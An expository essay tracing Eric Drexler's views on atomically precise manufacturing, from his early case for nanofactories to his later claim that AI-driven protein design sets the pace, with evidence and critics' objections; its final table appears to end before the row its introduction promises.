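# Eric Drexler's view that AI will drive atomically precise manufacturing

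## Atomically precise manufacturing and Drexler's case for it up to 2015

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making large objects with machinery that guides molecules into exact positions. The machines would be tens to hundreds of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, the width of a few atoms), and trillions of them would work side by side. Nobody has built such a system. The idea is mostly the work of Eric Drexler, an American engineer who outlined it in a 1981 paper and popularised it in the book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

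Around 2013, Drexler presented APM as achievable through an organised engineering programme. By 2024, he was arguing that AI would determine how fast it developed. The size of this shift depends on what he argued earlier, especially which parts of the work he already thought were hard.

### Chemistry guided by machines

*A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), interview notes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes an APM system as one that would take in simple, cheap molecules of elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of nanoscale devices would steer these molecules as they react, making a very wide range of products with every atom where the designer wanted it. Drexler treats "molecular manufacturing" as roughly the same thing as APM, and "molecular nanotechnology" as a broader and vaguer label.

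In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes reagents in a flask, where the molecules drift and collide at random, and relies on their shapes and reactivities to make the right ones bond. This limits how large and intricate an exactly specified product can be. In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, a report on nanotechnology and global problems, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) use the word "mechanosynthesis" for an alternative in which mechanically constrained motion brings reactive molecules together in a chosen order and geometry. Cells already do something like this. The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, follows genetic instructions to join building blocks into a chain, which then folds into a working molecule. Drexler proposes artificial machinery of the same general kind, extended to much stiffer and more varied materials.

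Many critics instead pictured a tiny hand that picks up single atoms and sets them down. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no pair of molecular fingers could grasp one atom and place it usefully. According to a review from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Drexler called this "fat-finger" argument a straw man in *Radical Abundance*. The first machines he has in mind would rely on the surrounding water to carry molecules, and later ones would bind and steer whole molecules. Smalley also attacked the idea of a universal assembler that could make anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that this phrase appears only in a section heading of *Engines of Creation*, which also states that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Still, the critics had some basis for their view. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, recalls that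 he first described assemblers as able to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", and that the early picture was of microscopic assemblers working in swarms.

Drexler later dropped the idea of swarms of self-copying microscopic assemblers. Analysis by him and others showed that they would be an inefficient way to manufacture anything, and the vision of runaway replicators, the "gray goo" of *Engines of Creation*, had put off many scientists. He replaced the assemblers with the nanofactory, a programmable machine about the size of a microwave oven, or larger, with its working parts fixed in place as in any factory.

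APM also differs from most of what is now called nanotechnology. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme set up in 2001, defines its field by size, up to 100 nanometres. That definition includes irregular particles of tens of millions of atoms, even if no two are alike. Drexler and Pamlin blame the conflict between definitions for many later problems, because the size-based definition determined what the programme would fund.

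### The soft path

Drexler favours a route that starts with proteins and DNA in water and moves in stages to stiff machinery that works in dry conditions. His 1981 paper proposed the first step, which was to redesign protein molecules to hold reactive groups in precise positions. Several generations of such work would lead to machines that could build three-dimensional structures to atomic specification.

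By 2013 molecular engineers had a quick and reliable way to make large, regular structures with hundreds to thousands of distinct attachment sites, thanks to a 2006 advance in DNA nanotechnology. Drexler and Pamlin open their report with a picture of a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. They expected proteins to supply the working parts and to bind other components to chosen sites on a DNA frame. Because the pieces assemble themselves, this first stage needs no nanoscale machine tools.

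The next stage is a device that Drexler compared to a 3D printer in the 2015 interview. It would assemble itself from biomolecules and operate in solution. Stepper motors controlled by external light signals would move its head along three axes in increments of about a nanometre. At each chosen spot, the head would strip a protective chemical group from the surface below, exposing a reactive site. A building block floating in the water would bind there when random thermal motion brought it to the site.

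Such a printer would be soft enough for heat to keep its parts jiggling, so it could select a site to within about a nanometre but could not position small molecules accurately. Its purpose would be to make better machines, with stiffer parts, finer control and a wider range of materials.

From there, machinery would gradually take over the solvent's jobs. The solvent, water, carries molecules everywhere without a conveyor and tumbles them through every possible orientation until one fits. Drexler suggested an intermediate design in which machinery controls where a molecule goes while thermal motion still turns it the right way round. He advised keeping the solvent for as long as possible, because mechanical replacements for it are complicated. He had written little about this stage, which looks like the least developed part of the route between what chemists can make and the machine that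 the large economic claims are about.

The last stage of the development Drexler described is the nanofactory. Its smallest devices would each specialise in one kind of molecule, since specialised devices run faster and waste less, and a large factory would be versatile because it contained many kinds of device. It would work from data files, as 3D printers do, and make strong solids such as diamond, graphene and aluminium oxide, along with semiconductors and solar cells. Drexler expected its products to match everything modern industry makes and to go further.

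### How fast a nanofactory might run

Much of the excitement about APM comes from speed, and the 2015 notes contain a worked example. Suppose a transport mechanism carries molecular parts past a processing device at 10 centimetres per second, a gentle walking pace for an insect, with the parts spaced 1 nanometre apart. Dividing the speed by the spacing gives the number of parts that arrive each second:

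0.1 m/s ÷ 0.000000001 m = 100,000,000 per second

The device could therefore perform about 100 million reactions a second. Drexler cut this figure by a factor of 100, to 1 million a second, to allow for the long chains of devices and the larger assembly machines that a real system would need. At that rate, he estimated, a metre-scale nanofactory could make enough parts for another of the same size in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling.

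A rough calculation helps explain the number. In 1,000 seconds, each slowed-down device completes a billion operations. A solid diamond cube 100 nanometres on a side contains about 180 million atoms, so a device of that size, adding one atom per operation, would process more than five times its own volume in diamond. The surplus has to account for the frames, the motors and all the larger machinery. The 1992 design in *Nanosystems* was more modest. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it would make an object of about 1 kilogram in about an hour, through ten stages of progressively larger machines.

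These figures rest on a scaling law. An arm a million times shorter, moving at the same speed, finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. Drexler and Pamlin estimated that operating frequency would be about a million times higher than in conventional machinery, with a similar gain in the mass processed per unit mass of equipment. They also estimated that materials would cost less than a tenth of what they do in present production, labour, land and machinery less than a hundredth each, and energy about the same. The estimate for machinery is so low because the factories can make more factories.

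These calculations of rates and costs assume a nanofactory that already works and seldom makes an error. They cannot settle the separate dispute over whether anyone can build one.

### A problem of organisation

Drexler (2013) presented the case to a general audience in *Radical Abundance* in May of that year, the same month as his report with Pamlin. Drexler and Pamlin argued that engineers can learn what some machines would do before anyone has the tools to build them. They reasoned that science already describes how atoms and molecules behave, and that computers can predict this behaviour well enough for engineering in structures chosen because they are easy to model. They used deliberately low figures for every component, so that any error in their estimates would tend to understate performance. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School that September, Drexler compared the situation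 to spaceflight in the early twentieth century, when people who paid attention to the physics could see that rockets could reach orbit, decades before one did.

By 2013, chemists had made exact structures of about a million atoms, up from about a dozen a century earlier. Drexler argued that the greatest challenges holding APM back "aren't technical or scientific, but institutional and informational". Research money had gone to nanomaterials, he said, scientists had mistaken ideas of what APM involved, and the relevant work was scattered across small laboratories pursuing questions in their own specialties. Separately invented components rarely add up to a machine unless someone decides what each part must do and makes them fit, whereas scientific knowledge can accumulate without that planning. The Space Review's review of the book highlighted his complaint that confusion over what "nanotechnology"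 meant had kept engineering approaches out of the field.

Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, recorded two earlier attempts to fix this. In 2006 the official review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative included a feasibility assessment. By Drexler's account, its panel found no fundamental problem in the analysis in *Nanosystems* but said such analysis could not be conclusive, particularly about reliability and thermodynamic efficiency. The panel recommended funding further research, but this recommendation was dropped from the executive summary. The following year a group of sponsors, working with several US national laboratories, produced a roadmap for APM, which had little visible effect. Drexler thought it lacked the right sponsors and some key participants, and that its recommendations were too diffuse.

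Drexler was a party to the 2006 quarrel, so his account of it needs some caution. In a 2013 opinion piece, he describes the preliminary assessments of APM, including one by the US National Academy of Sciences, as favourable. That is generous, since the Academy's review found no fundamental errors but reached no firm conclusion. The finding does support the narrower point that a review under pressure to reach a negative verdict did not refute APM.

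Peter (2013), a sympathetic reader reviewing *Radical Abundance* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, also had doubts about the pace. He accepted much of the book's picture of future wealth but found no convincing argument for its prediction that progress would someday accelerate. This objection is a good one, because explaining why progress has been slow does not by itself give a reason to expect the obstacles to go away. He also complained that Drexler documented recent advances poorly. From the book alone, he would have suspected that the million-atom DNA structures were simpler and more repetitive than Drexler implied.

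### Ten years, on conditions

Drexler hedged his forecasts. In October 2014 he told Beckstead that APM would not arrive for a long time without a change in perceptions and research directions. If there were wide agreement on the route, however, it would be "hard to rule out" APM within ten years of the start of a well-funded, well-focused and well-structured programme. He proposed a first step that was modest compared with the goal, which was for a philanthropist to pay for some meetings. Experts would assess feasibility, examine the soft path and write a better roadmap, and if that went well, the ordinary funders of science would pay for the rest.

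Three months later, in the Open Philanthropy interview, he said that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised and properly focused effort could possibly produce them in that time. This is compatible with his earlier statement, which concerned what a programme might do once it existed, because in the interview he also took into account that there was no sign of one. The ten years ended in January 2025 without a nanofactory, as he expected. His conditional estimate remains untested, and "hard to rule out" did not mean that success was likely.

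### Hard to design, or hard to make

In the same interview, Drexler described a continuous gradient from soft to hard nanotechnology, along which the difficulty shifts from design to fabrication. This shift matters more for the later argument about AI than any of the dates. In soft systems, which assemble themselves in solution, "the design aspect is difficult, while actual fabrication is relatively simple", because laboratories can already synthesise the large molecules and let them assemble. In hard systems, "design is simple, though fabrication is not yet possible".

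Diamond-like machine parts are easier to design than proteins, mostly because they are stiff. A protein is a flexible chain whose final shape depends on many weak forces acting at once. Protein designers must choose an amino-acid sequence that will fold into the shape they want and do the job they want, which requires predicting a complicated physical process. A gear made of diamond-like material keeps the shape it was designed to have. Standard chemistry software could already model such parts in 2013, but nobody could make them.

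Drexler's list of useful preparations for APM still included a lot of design work, even though APM is at the end of the gradient where design is supposed to be easy: a design language and compiler for nanoscale devices, quantum-chemistry studies of the reactions involved, a catalogue of parts, and worked designs for products such as computers and solar cells.

On biological molecules, Drexler's report with Pamlin comes close to claiming that working out what to build limits progress more than building and testing do, which might be called the design bottleneck. Techniques for producing these molecules were already powerful, they wrote, so the problem was "not one of production, but of determining what to produce". They listed three sources of help, which did not include AI. Science would improve the predictive models, better software would let engineers explore designs, and laboratory evolution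 would improve molecules by variation and selection. Design tools had lagged, they added, because researchers had written most molecular modelling software to answer scientific questions.

Drexler also expected better fabrication to make computational design more effective. Drug developers had more success with trial and error than with designing molecules on a computer, and he suggested that the biomolecular printer could change this by letting researchers test a new design almost at once.

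*Radical Abundance* seems to contain little about AI. None of the eighteen chapter titles in the table of contents posted by Barnes & Noble mentions it, including chapter 14, "How to Accelerate Progress". Chapter titles are weak evidence about what a book leaves out, but these fit an argument in which the missing element was coordination among people. In the 2015 interview, AI came up mainly as something that APM would affect by making computing far cheaper.

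*Engines of Creation*, published 27 years earlier, was bolder. According to the Foresight Institute's history of the period, Drexler saw a particular synergy between being able to place atoms at will and knowing which arrangements would be useful. That led him to AI, and to what he called "Engines of Design", machine intelligence that would automate scientific inquiry and engineering. He left open whether such machines would be conscious. Foresight Institute's *Automated Engineering with Genetic Algorithms* notes that the book's glossary has an entry for automated engineering, and discusses a much more modest example, software that searched billions of combinations of factors to improve diesel engines.

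Drexler's later view is therefore partly a return to his 1986 view. Foresight describes atomically precise manufacturing as the means of building things and AI as the means of working out what is worth building. The later view, that AI sets the pace, gives AI a much larger role.

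## The later view: AI services and protein design set the pace

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), a report written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how AI could come to automate research and engineering in general. None of its forty sections discusses APM. Some years later, in a short essay, Drexler made the specific claim that AI sets the pace of progress towards APM. People often credit the report with this claim, and it does contain much of the reasoning, but readers have to add the step from AI research to molecular machinery themselves.

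### General ability as a set of services

When Drexler was writing the report, most work on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) described a single machine with its own goals that would rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler calls this an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent. He thought the idea borrowed too much from biology. Animals learn, act and survive as individuals, but software developers can pool the experience of a million machines, train a new version centrally, test it and send out copies.

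His alternative is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service here is a task that a system performs for a person or another program using limited time and resources, such as translating a sentence or designing an aircraft part. Creating a new service means finding out what the client wants, then designing a system, training it, testing it and continuing to improve it. If AI can do this work too, the collection of services can produce new ones as people need them. Drexler counts that open-ended capacity as general intelligence, even if no single system in the collection can do everything. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

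Translation is his favourite example. A translator that knew all of chemistry would translate a chemistry book better, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another. CAIS also allows for agents, such as self-driving cars, but they are products of the development process and do not run it.

Large language models are quite unlike the specialised systems Drexler had in mind, because one general model can translate, write code and hold a conversation. By 2023 he accepted that this weakened his argument that general agents would be harder to build than services. The concession is important for AI safety but matters little for APM, because a single broad model that could design molecular machinery would speed up the work just as well as a collection of narrow ones.

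### Automating research one task at a time

The core of the report's introduction is a short argument about AI research:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Drexler offers as a hypothesis. In his view, taking advanced AI seriously means accepting this premise. In the 2018 talk, he recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing the settings that govern a neural network's training, a labour-intensive part of building one, would require human judgement. Drexler replied, "Do you take AI seriously or not?" A DeepMind paper then showed that software could choose these settings better than people.

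Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and no machine has to modify itself for this to happen. Drexler expected people to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time, and to keep deciding which range of options the software should search. He thought automating even narrow searches could greatly shorten the time between having an idea and testing it.

The same form of argument covers nanotechnology. What follows is a reconstruction, because Drexler does not make this extension in the report:

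1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The work that people do towards APM, such as choosing protein sequences, calculating how molecules will react and running experiments, consists of human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up that work.

This version of the argument is as valid as the original but has less force, partly because it lacks most of the feedback between AI and nanotechnology. Apart from the data it yields, a better protein does little to speed up the design of the next one, so progress in nanotechnology speeds up mainly because progress in AI does. Drexler has long expected APM to make computing far cheaper, which would speed up AI in turn, but only late in the process. Research also involves waiting, which is not a task that AI could take over. Cells need time to grow and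 reactions need time to finish, whoever runs the experiment.

The argument also leaves open how large the speed-up would be. Suppose a project spends 80% of its time on design and 20% on making and testing things, and AI makes design 100 times faster. The project then takes 20.8% of the original time, so it runs almost five times as fast. If the shares are reversed, it takes 80.2% of the original time and runs only about 25% faster. The conclusion that AI sets the pace, rather than merely helps, therefore requires the further claim that design is the bottleneck. The reconstructed argument would apply equally well to shipbuilding, so it cannot show that APM is special in this respect.

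In 2013, Drexler said that APM mainly lacked organisation. He expects AI to take over management as well as technical work in fields like medical research. In APM, AI could then help decide what each component must do and whether the pieces will fit together, which he had complained nobody was doing. The work would still need someone who wanted the result enough to pay for it.

### A service for engineering design

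Drexler described in some detail how AI services could do engineering design, the service that matters most to atomically precise manufacturing. He chose this example because it looks dangerous on the older picture of AI, as the system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people. He proposed splitting the job into parts, none of which has a goal of changing the world.

A conversational interface turns the client's ordinary language, sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs into an informal description of what the client wants. A second component translates that description into a formal technical specification, consulting the client as the objectives become clearer. The core of the system then repeatedly generates a candidate design, simulates it, and scores the result against the objectives and constraints. Useful new designs go into a shared library for later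 projects to build on. Designs that survive screening and comparison with their rivals may be built, and experience with the finished products informs the next round of design.

For example, an engineer might want a protein that holds a reactive molecule at a chosen spot on a DNA frame (the example is not Drexler's). The conversation would establish what the protein is for. The specification would set out which molecule it must hold, how firmly, and how much movement is acceptable. The loop would propose amino-acid sequences, predict how each one folds, and score the predicted shapes. A successful design would then go into the library for others with similar needs.

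This scheme fits Drexler's older plans for APM surprisingly well. The design language he wanted in 2015 corresponds to the formal specification, the catalogue of parts corresponds to the shared library, and the quantum-chemistry studies would provide part of the information the simulator needs. He wanted much of this before he had a theory of who or what would use it.

The loop depends on the accuracy of its simulator. If the simulation is reliable, the system can test and discard thousands of bad designs, using little computer time on each. If it is unreliable, somebody has to make each candidate to find out whether it works, and the loop can run only as fast as the laboratory work. Protein designers were in roughly that position for decades.

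Drexler expected different AI systems to handle different kinds of design. He noted that the methods for designing computer chips differ from those for aircraft structures or organic synthesis, and that combining diverse subsystems into a working whole takes yet another skill. APM would need at least organic synthesis and the ability to combine subsystems. He also treated human oversight as part of the service, since a design is only good if it is what people want.

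### Applications outside the fast loop

In the report, Drexler separates basic AI technology (algorithms, training methods and the tools for developing them) from applications that act on the world. Basic technology can improve in a fast loop with little human participation, because a better training algorithm does not directly affect anyone. People can set the goals and watch for trouble from outside the loop without slowing it down.

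Applications, by contrast, usually affect people directly, and many require repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement. Drexler places them outside the fast loop and beyond the scope of that discussion.

By this division, research towards APM is an application. It takes place in laboratories, uses materials and money, and could lead to products that regulators would want to know about. The fast loop would provide better tools for this research, but the research would not move at the loop's speed. The report therefore does not support the idea that nanotechnology will arrive almost as soon as AI can improve itself.

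In the report's overview, however, Drexler writes that basic research "sets the overall pace of technological progress", and the context makes clear that he means basic research in AI. This is the closest the report comes to the later claim about APM. The two positions are compatible if tools are the scarce resource. A laboratory that waits years for a usable design gains a great deal from a better design tool, even if its experiments go no faster.

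His discussion of medical research suggests how he would expect a physical science to change. Developing a single treatment already draws on many kinds of expertise, and he expects different AI systems to take over different parts of the work, rather than one machine being told to cure cancer. These parts include modelling biological systems, carrying out experiments, comparing research proposals and managing projects. Progress could be "incremental, yet swift". People would keep close control of spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, partly because the law requires it.

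### One mention of molecular engineering

The report refers to Drexler's old field only once, in the same discussion of medicine. After arguing that many AI systems would divide up the research, he adds that radical improvements in physical tools, "e.g., through molecular systems engineering", would not change the general picture. The words "nanotechnology" and "atomically precise" do not appear in the report's chapters. Molecules come up a few more times, but in ordinary examples of tasks neural networks can handle, such as predicting a compound's properties.

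In his official biography, *About the Author*, Drexler uses "molecular systems engineering" for the line of work that began with his 1981 paper and continued through *Nanosystems* and the 2007 roadmap project he led. So the aside refers to the technology behind APM, or at least to the work leading towards it. But it mentions molecular engineering only as a possible source of better instruments for medical research. Drexler does not claim there that AI will bring it about, or say how soon it might arrive.

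Drexler founded the field of APM, but his report of some 190 pages on what advanced AI could do gives it only three words. This may be because the report grew out of a debate about whether advanced AI would take the form of agents, and APM has little bearing on that. Drexler may also have kept APM out to protect the report's reception, though he did not say so. In the 2018 talk, he said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology and not about advanced AI, but that this had reversed: "You can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology." He offered this as an example of how the range of respectable opinion shifts.

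### Protein design, unblocked

Drexler stated this view explicitly in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*. The essay quotes a 2024 *Science* paper, so this version dates from 2024 or later. "Generative nanotechnology" is his newer name for APM, chosen to separate the idea from the nanomaterials research that had taken over the word "nanotechnology".

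The route Drexler proposed in 1981 depended on protein design, which proved possible but "remarkably difficult", and progress was disappointing for 40 years. Drexler argues that deep learning changed this. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He names two advances. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will fold into, and diffusion models, better known for making pictures, can generate new protein structures. He writes that with these advances the long-standing obstacle "has melted away" and the 1981 route is open again.

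Diffusion models fill one gap in the design loop by generating candidates, and structure predictors such as AlphaFold fill the other by helping to test them before anyone makes them. This is a more specific reason for optimism than the general argument about research tasks, because this software performs a particular step that held up the soft path.

However, the essay offers little evidence that the obstacle has gone. Its only support is a sentence from the *Science* paper, which states that deep learning has revolutionised the prediction and design of protein structures. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that anyone can now design a protein machine with moving parts. Drexler himself lists "protein systems engineering" among the work still to be done.

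His explanation for the lost decades has also changed somewhat. In 2013 he put most of the blame on how research was organised, but he now gives much more weight to the technical difficulty of design. He still makes the older complaint in the essay, writing that nanomaterials researchers "hijacked" the word and that most people forgot the original path. Both causes could have been at work, and his report with Pamlin had already identified design as the difficulty with biological molecules. The change of emphasis matters for a forecast because better protein software could help a great deal if design was the main problem, but not much if poor organisation was.

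### Several generations still to come

Drexler writes that the chain of developments from protein systems to a nanofactory "remains long", running through several further generations of materials and devices. The essay describes machinery that brings molecules together with a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, ten times finer than the biomolecular printer in his 2015 plan could achieve.

Drexler then states his later view most plainly: "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." The essay gives no argument for this claim, and it needs one because in 2015 he said nearly the opposite about the final stage of development, where he saw fabrication as the obstacle. Even the new essay includes a note that existing molecular dynamics software, which calculates how atoms move, can easily model the machinery required. If the last machines are easy to model but impossible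 to make, fabrication looks like the bottleneck at that stage.

The two statements can be reconciled, though this is again a reconstruction. On the soft path, each generation of machines makes the next, so once one generation works, the remaining task is to design its successor. A factory containing trillions of devices is hard to design even if individual parts, such as gears, are easy. The middle stages, where machinery replaces the solvent, also look hard to design.

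This reading makes the claim coherent, but it assumes that each generation will be able to build the next one without long delays. Success in protein design does little to support this assumption about fabrication. The later view's claim about the recent past, that AI has removed an obstacle, is much better founded than its claim about the future.

### Nanotechnology becomes secondary

Drexler's hopes for atomically precise manufacturing are as large as ever, but he puts surprisingly little weight on it in this essay. He expects it to cut the mass and cost of spacecraft by a factor of ten or more, make it possible to restore the atmosphere within decades, and allow medical treatment cell by cell. He calls the essay a "heads-up", tells readers at the start that they can largely set these prospects aside for present purposes, and writes near the end that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies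 are secondary."

His argument rests on what he calls general implementation capacity, the ability of people to achieve large goals by designing, building and running complex systems. AI would expand this capacity through robotics, greater production capacity and automated research at the same time. These are all more mundane than APM, but he thinks they lead in broadly the same direction. A policymaker who plans for AI-driven abundance will therefore be roughly right whether or not anyone builds a nanofactory.

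In 2013, Drexler expected radical abundance to come from APM itself. His wider argument no longer depends on APM, which makes the later view easier to defend. But it also gives him less reason to argue for APM in detail, and the essay refers readers who want the physics to *Nanosystems* (1992).

His more recent writing seems to keep to this order of priority. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring guide to the newsletter, groups its themes under the likely course of technology, the mistake of imagining AI as a person, and the chance that rival powers will find cooperation better than an arms race. Nanotechnology is not one of these headings. The guide also draws a lesson from Drexler that the path to large effects may go around what looks like a hard bottleneck. For APM, this could mean that AI finds an easier route to the nanofactory, but it could equally mean that the large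 effects come from somewhere else first. The second reading is closer to what Drexler's own essay implies.

The later view also has no timetable. In 2014 Drexler said that ten years would be hard to rule out for a well-run programme. The essay on generative nanotechnologies gives no figure, and according to the guide, he has little to say about which effects of AI will arrive first.

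## Is design really the bottleneck? Evidence and objections

Drexler's claim that AI has removed the obstacle in protein design is easier to check than his forecast that design will also hold back the later stages of atomically precise manufacturing.

### What AI has done for protein design

A protein's function depends on its folded shape, and for decades the only reliable way to learn that shape was to measure it in a laboratory. In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large.

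RFdiffusion, a diffusion model that David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released in 2023, designs protein backbones by refining a random cloud of amino-acid positions step by step into a plausible shape. Other software then chooses a sequence that should fold into that shape. When Baker's group used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind to five chosen targets, about 19% of the designs worked, roughly a hundred times the rate of the group's earlier method. This cut the number of candidates a laboratory had to make for each success from some 500 to about five.

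RoseTTAFold All-Atom, described in the 2024 paper that Drexler quotes, extended this kind of modelling to small molecules. Its developers used a generative version to design proteins that bind three such molecules, including heme, the iron-containing molecule that carries oxygen in blood. This is closer to what Drexler needs, because his 1981 plan depends on proteins that hold small reactive groups.

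In 2025, Baker's group designed working serine hydrolases, enzymes that break a chemical bond through a sequence of steps. The enzymes' measured structures matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres, but the best enzyme was still around a thousand times less efficient than the fastest natural ones. The same year, Tanja Kortemme's group at the University of California, San Francisco, designed proteins that switch between two shapes.

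In 2014, before these advances, the sceptic Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, said that work with DNA was increasingly possible but work with proteins was not (GiveWell, *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*). Much has changed since then, and Drexler's claim holds up well on this point, although most designs still fail and good enzymes remain hard to design.

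### From a designed protein to a programmable machine

None of these proteins can move to a position an operator chooses and start a reaction there. The molecular printer, the first machine on Drexler's soft path, is meant to do that. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) records what Drexler and Marblestone, who was then working on neurobiology at MIT, thought building one would require. They had recently helped run a workshop on the subject.

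The printer's building blocks would contain a few hundred atoms each. Designed proteins could bind them, but the printer would also need motors, a frame and controls. A protein with two shapes is much simpler than a print head that moves in one-nanometre steps. In a frame 100 nanometres on a side, such a head would have about 100 positions along each axis, or a million in all.

The 0.1 nanometre figures for proteins describe how closely a molecule's average shape matches a model. Drexler wants APM machinery to bring molecules together with about that precision, but a protein in warm water keeps flexing around its average shape, as his soft printer would.

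Drexler estimated that three to six research groups could develop an effective prototype for $10–20 million a year over three to five years, or $30–100 million in total. Marblestone's estimate was about $50 million. Both wanted several laboratories to work on each technical problem, because any one laboratory's approach had "a considerable probability of failure". They attributed this risk to the inherent difficulty of biomolecular research. Better design software should make failure less likely, so these cost estimates may now be too high.

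Most workshop participants also thought that anything useful a first printer could make would be easier to make by self-assembly, a problem that software does little to solve. They hoped the demonstration would be exciting enough to attract money anyway.

### Whether stiff machinery would work

Doubts about the final stage of APM are more fundamental, because the machinery may not perform as Drexler calculated. The US National Research Council's 2006 review gave the subject four pages and found no fundamental error in *Nanosystems*. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the committee found Drexler's work hard to evaluate because it fell outside both ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things people can build soon. The committee concluded that the error rates, speeds and efficiencies such systems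 might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

Drexler's reply in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that the committee's recommendations were favourable, doesn't supply the missing error rates.

Open Philanthropy investigated APM mainly by talking to five people, including Drexler and Jones. They generally found some form of APM plausible in principle, and Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. It did not try to judge the technical arguments itself, so its report is better evidence about expert opinion than about physics. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the report, had previously worked with Drexler.

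Jones had already published a more detailed critique on his blog, in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Four of his challenges concern whether the machinery would run:

- **Stability.** Designers of nanoscale gears assume that a part will hold together if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Real surfaces often rearrange themselves. Some tiny diamond clusters, for example, are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon.
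- **Thermal motion.** At room temperature, parts constantly flex. *Nanosystems* shows that the tip of a positioning arm can stay within an atom's width of its target, but Jones points out that the mountings and every other part would wobble too.
- **Friction.** Where Jones could compare the estimates of sliding friction in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The extra heat would make unstable parts even less stable.
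- **Sealing.** The machinery needs an extremely clean vacuum, yet it must take in raw materials. Natural molecular pumps let some wrong molecules through, and they work because they are flexible.

His other two challenges are that the proposed electric motor exists only in outline and that nobody has explained how to get from soft, wet machines to hard, dry ones.

On the last point, Drexler proposed in his 2015 Open Philanthropy interview to phase out the solvent gradually, but this is still only a sketch. A few months earlier, Jones had told GiveWell that it was completely unclear how anyone would make the transition, though he could not rule it out.

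In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) argues that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with objections about thermal motion. Though he is enthusiastic about Drexler's ideas, he says only that the mathematics seems to work "enough to be interesting", perhaps with lower speeds and strengths than the book suggests. He found only a handful of relevant published experiments.

Jones once said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies of his objections. That seems a reasonable response to a theory with no known fatal error and very little data.

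### Building with carbon, two atoms at a time

Some of the data has since come from the hard path, which skips proteins and uses microscopes to build directly with stiff materials. Early attempts went badly. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was so hard to image, and switched to silicon.

The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has now got much further. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally images a surface by measuring the current that flows to a sharp metal tip. Here the moving part is a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules on the surface below both image the chip and react with it.

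The team first strips two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site, and removes an iodine cap from one of the molecules to expose its carbon pair. They line up the pair with the site, turn off the voltage, and bring the surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking an image after each step. When the image changes, the carbon has moved across. The team drew an X from nine pairs (18 atoms) and made four-carbon chains by adding second pairs to existing ones.

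Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded in 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of attempts. Together, these rates give about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without an error. At 97% per step, a 100-step sequence would succeed only about 5% of the time. For an even chance of completing a million steps, the failure rate would have to be about one in 1.4 million, unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview on a cryonics website, reports one rudimentary repair in related work, in which researchers noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it.

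The results count against Richard Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection that a tool could not reliably let go of a reactive fragment, which he raised in his exchange with Drexler in the chemistry magazine C&EN. They are much weaker evidence against Jones's doubts, which were mostly about room temperature. The experiment ran at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, and Jones had written that he would not exclude such machines working at 3 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum.

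They are also awkward for Drexler, who in 2016 knew of no promising approach to APM that used these microscopes. He said that individual reactions were difficult to make work and unreliable when they did, which looks too pessimistic now. His other objections still apply. The microscopes carry out one reaction at a time, their controls are too big to run many tools in parallel, and he had seen no credible plan for using them to make a three-dimensional machine.

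### How much time faster design would save

The time AI saves depends on design's share of the work. The table shows this for a programme that would take ten years without AI, and includes a case in which AI also doubles the speed of everything else.

| | Design is 80% of the work | Design is 30% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 years | 10 years |
| Design 100 times faster | 2.1 years | 7.0 years |
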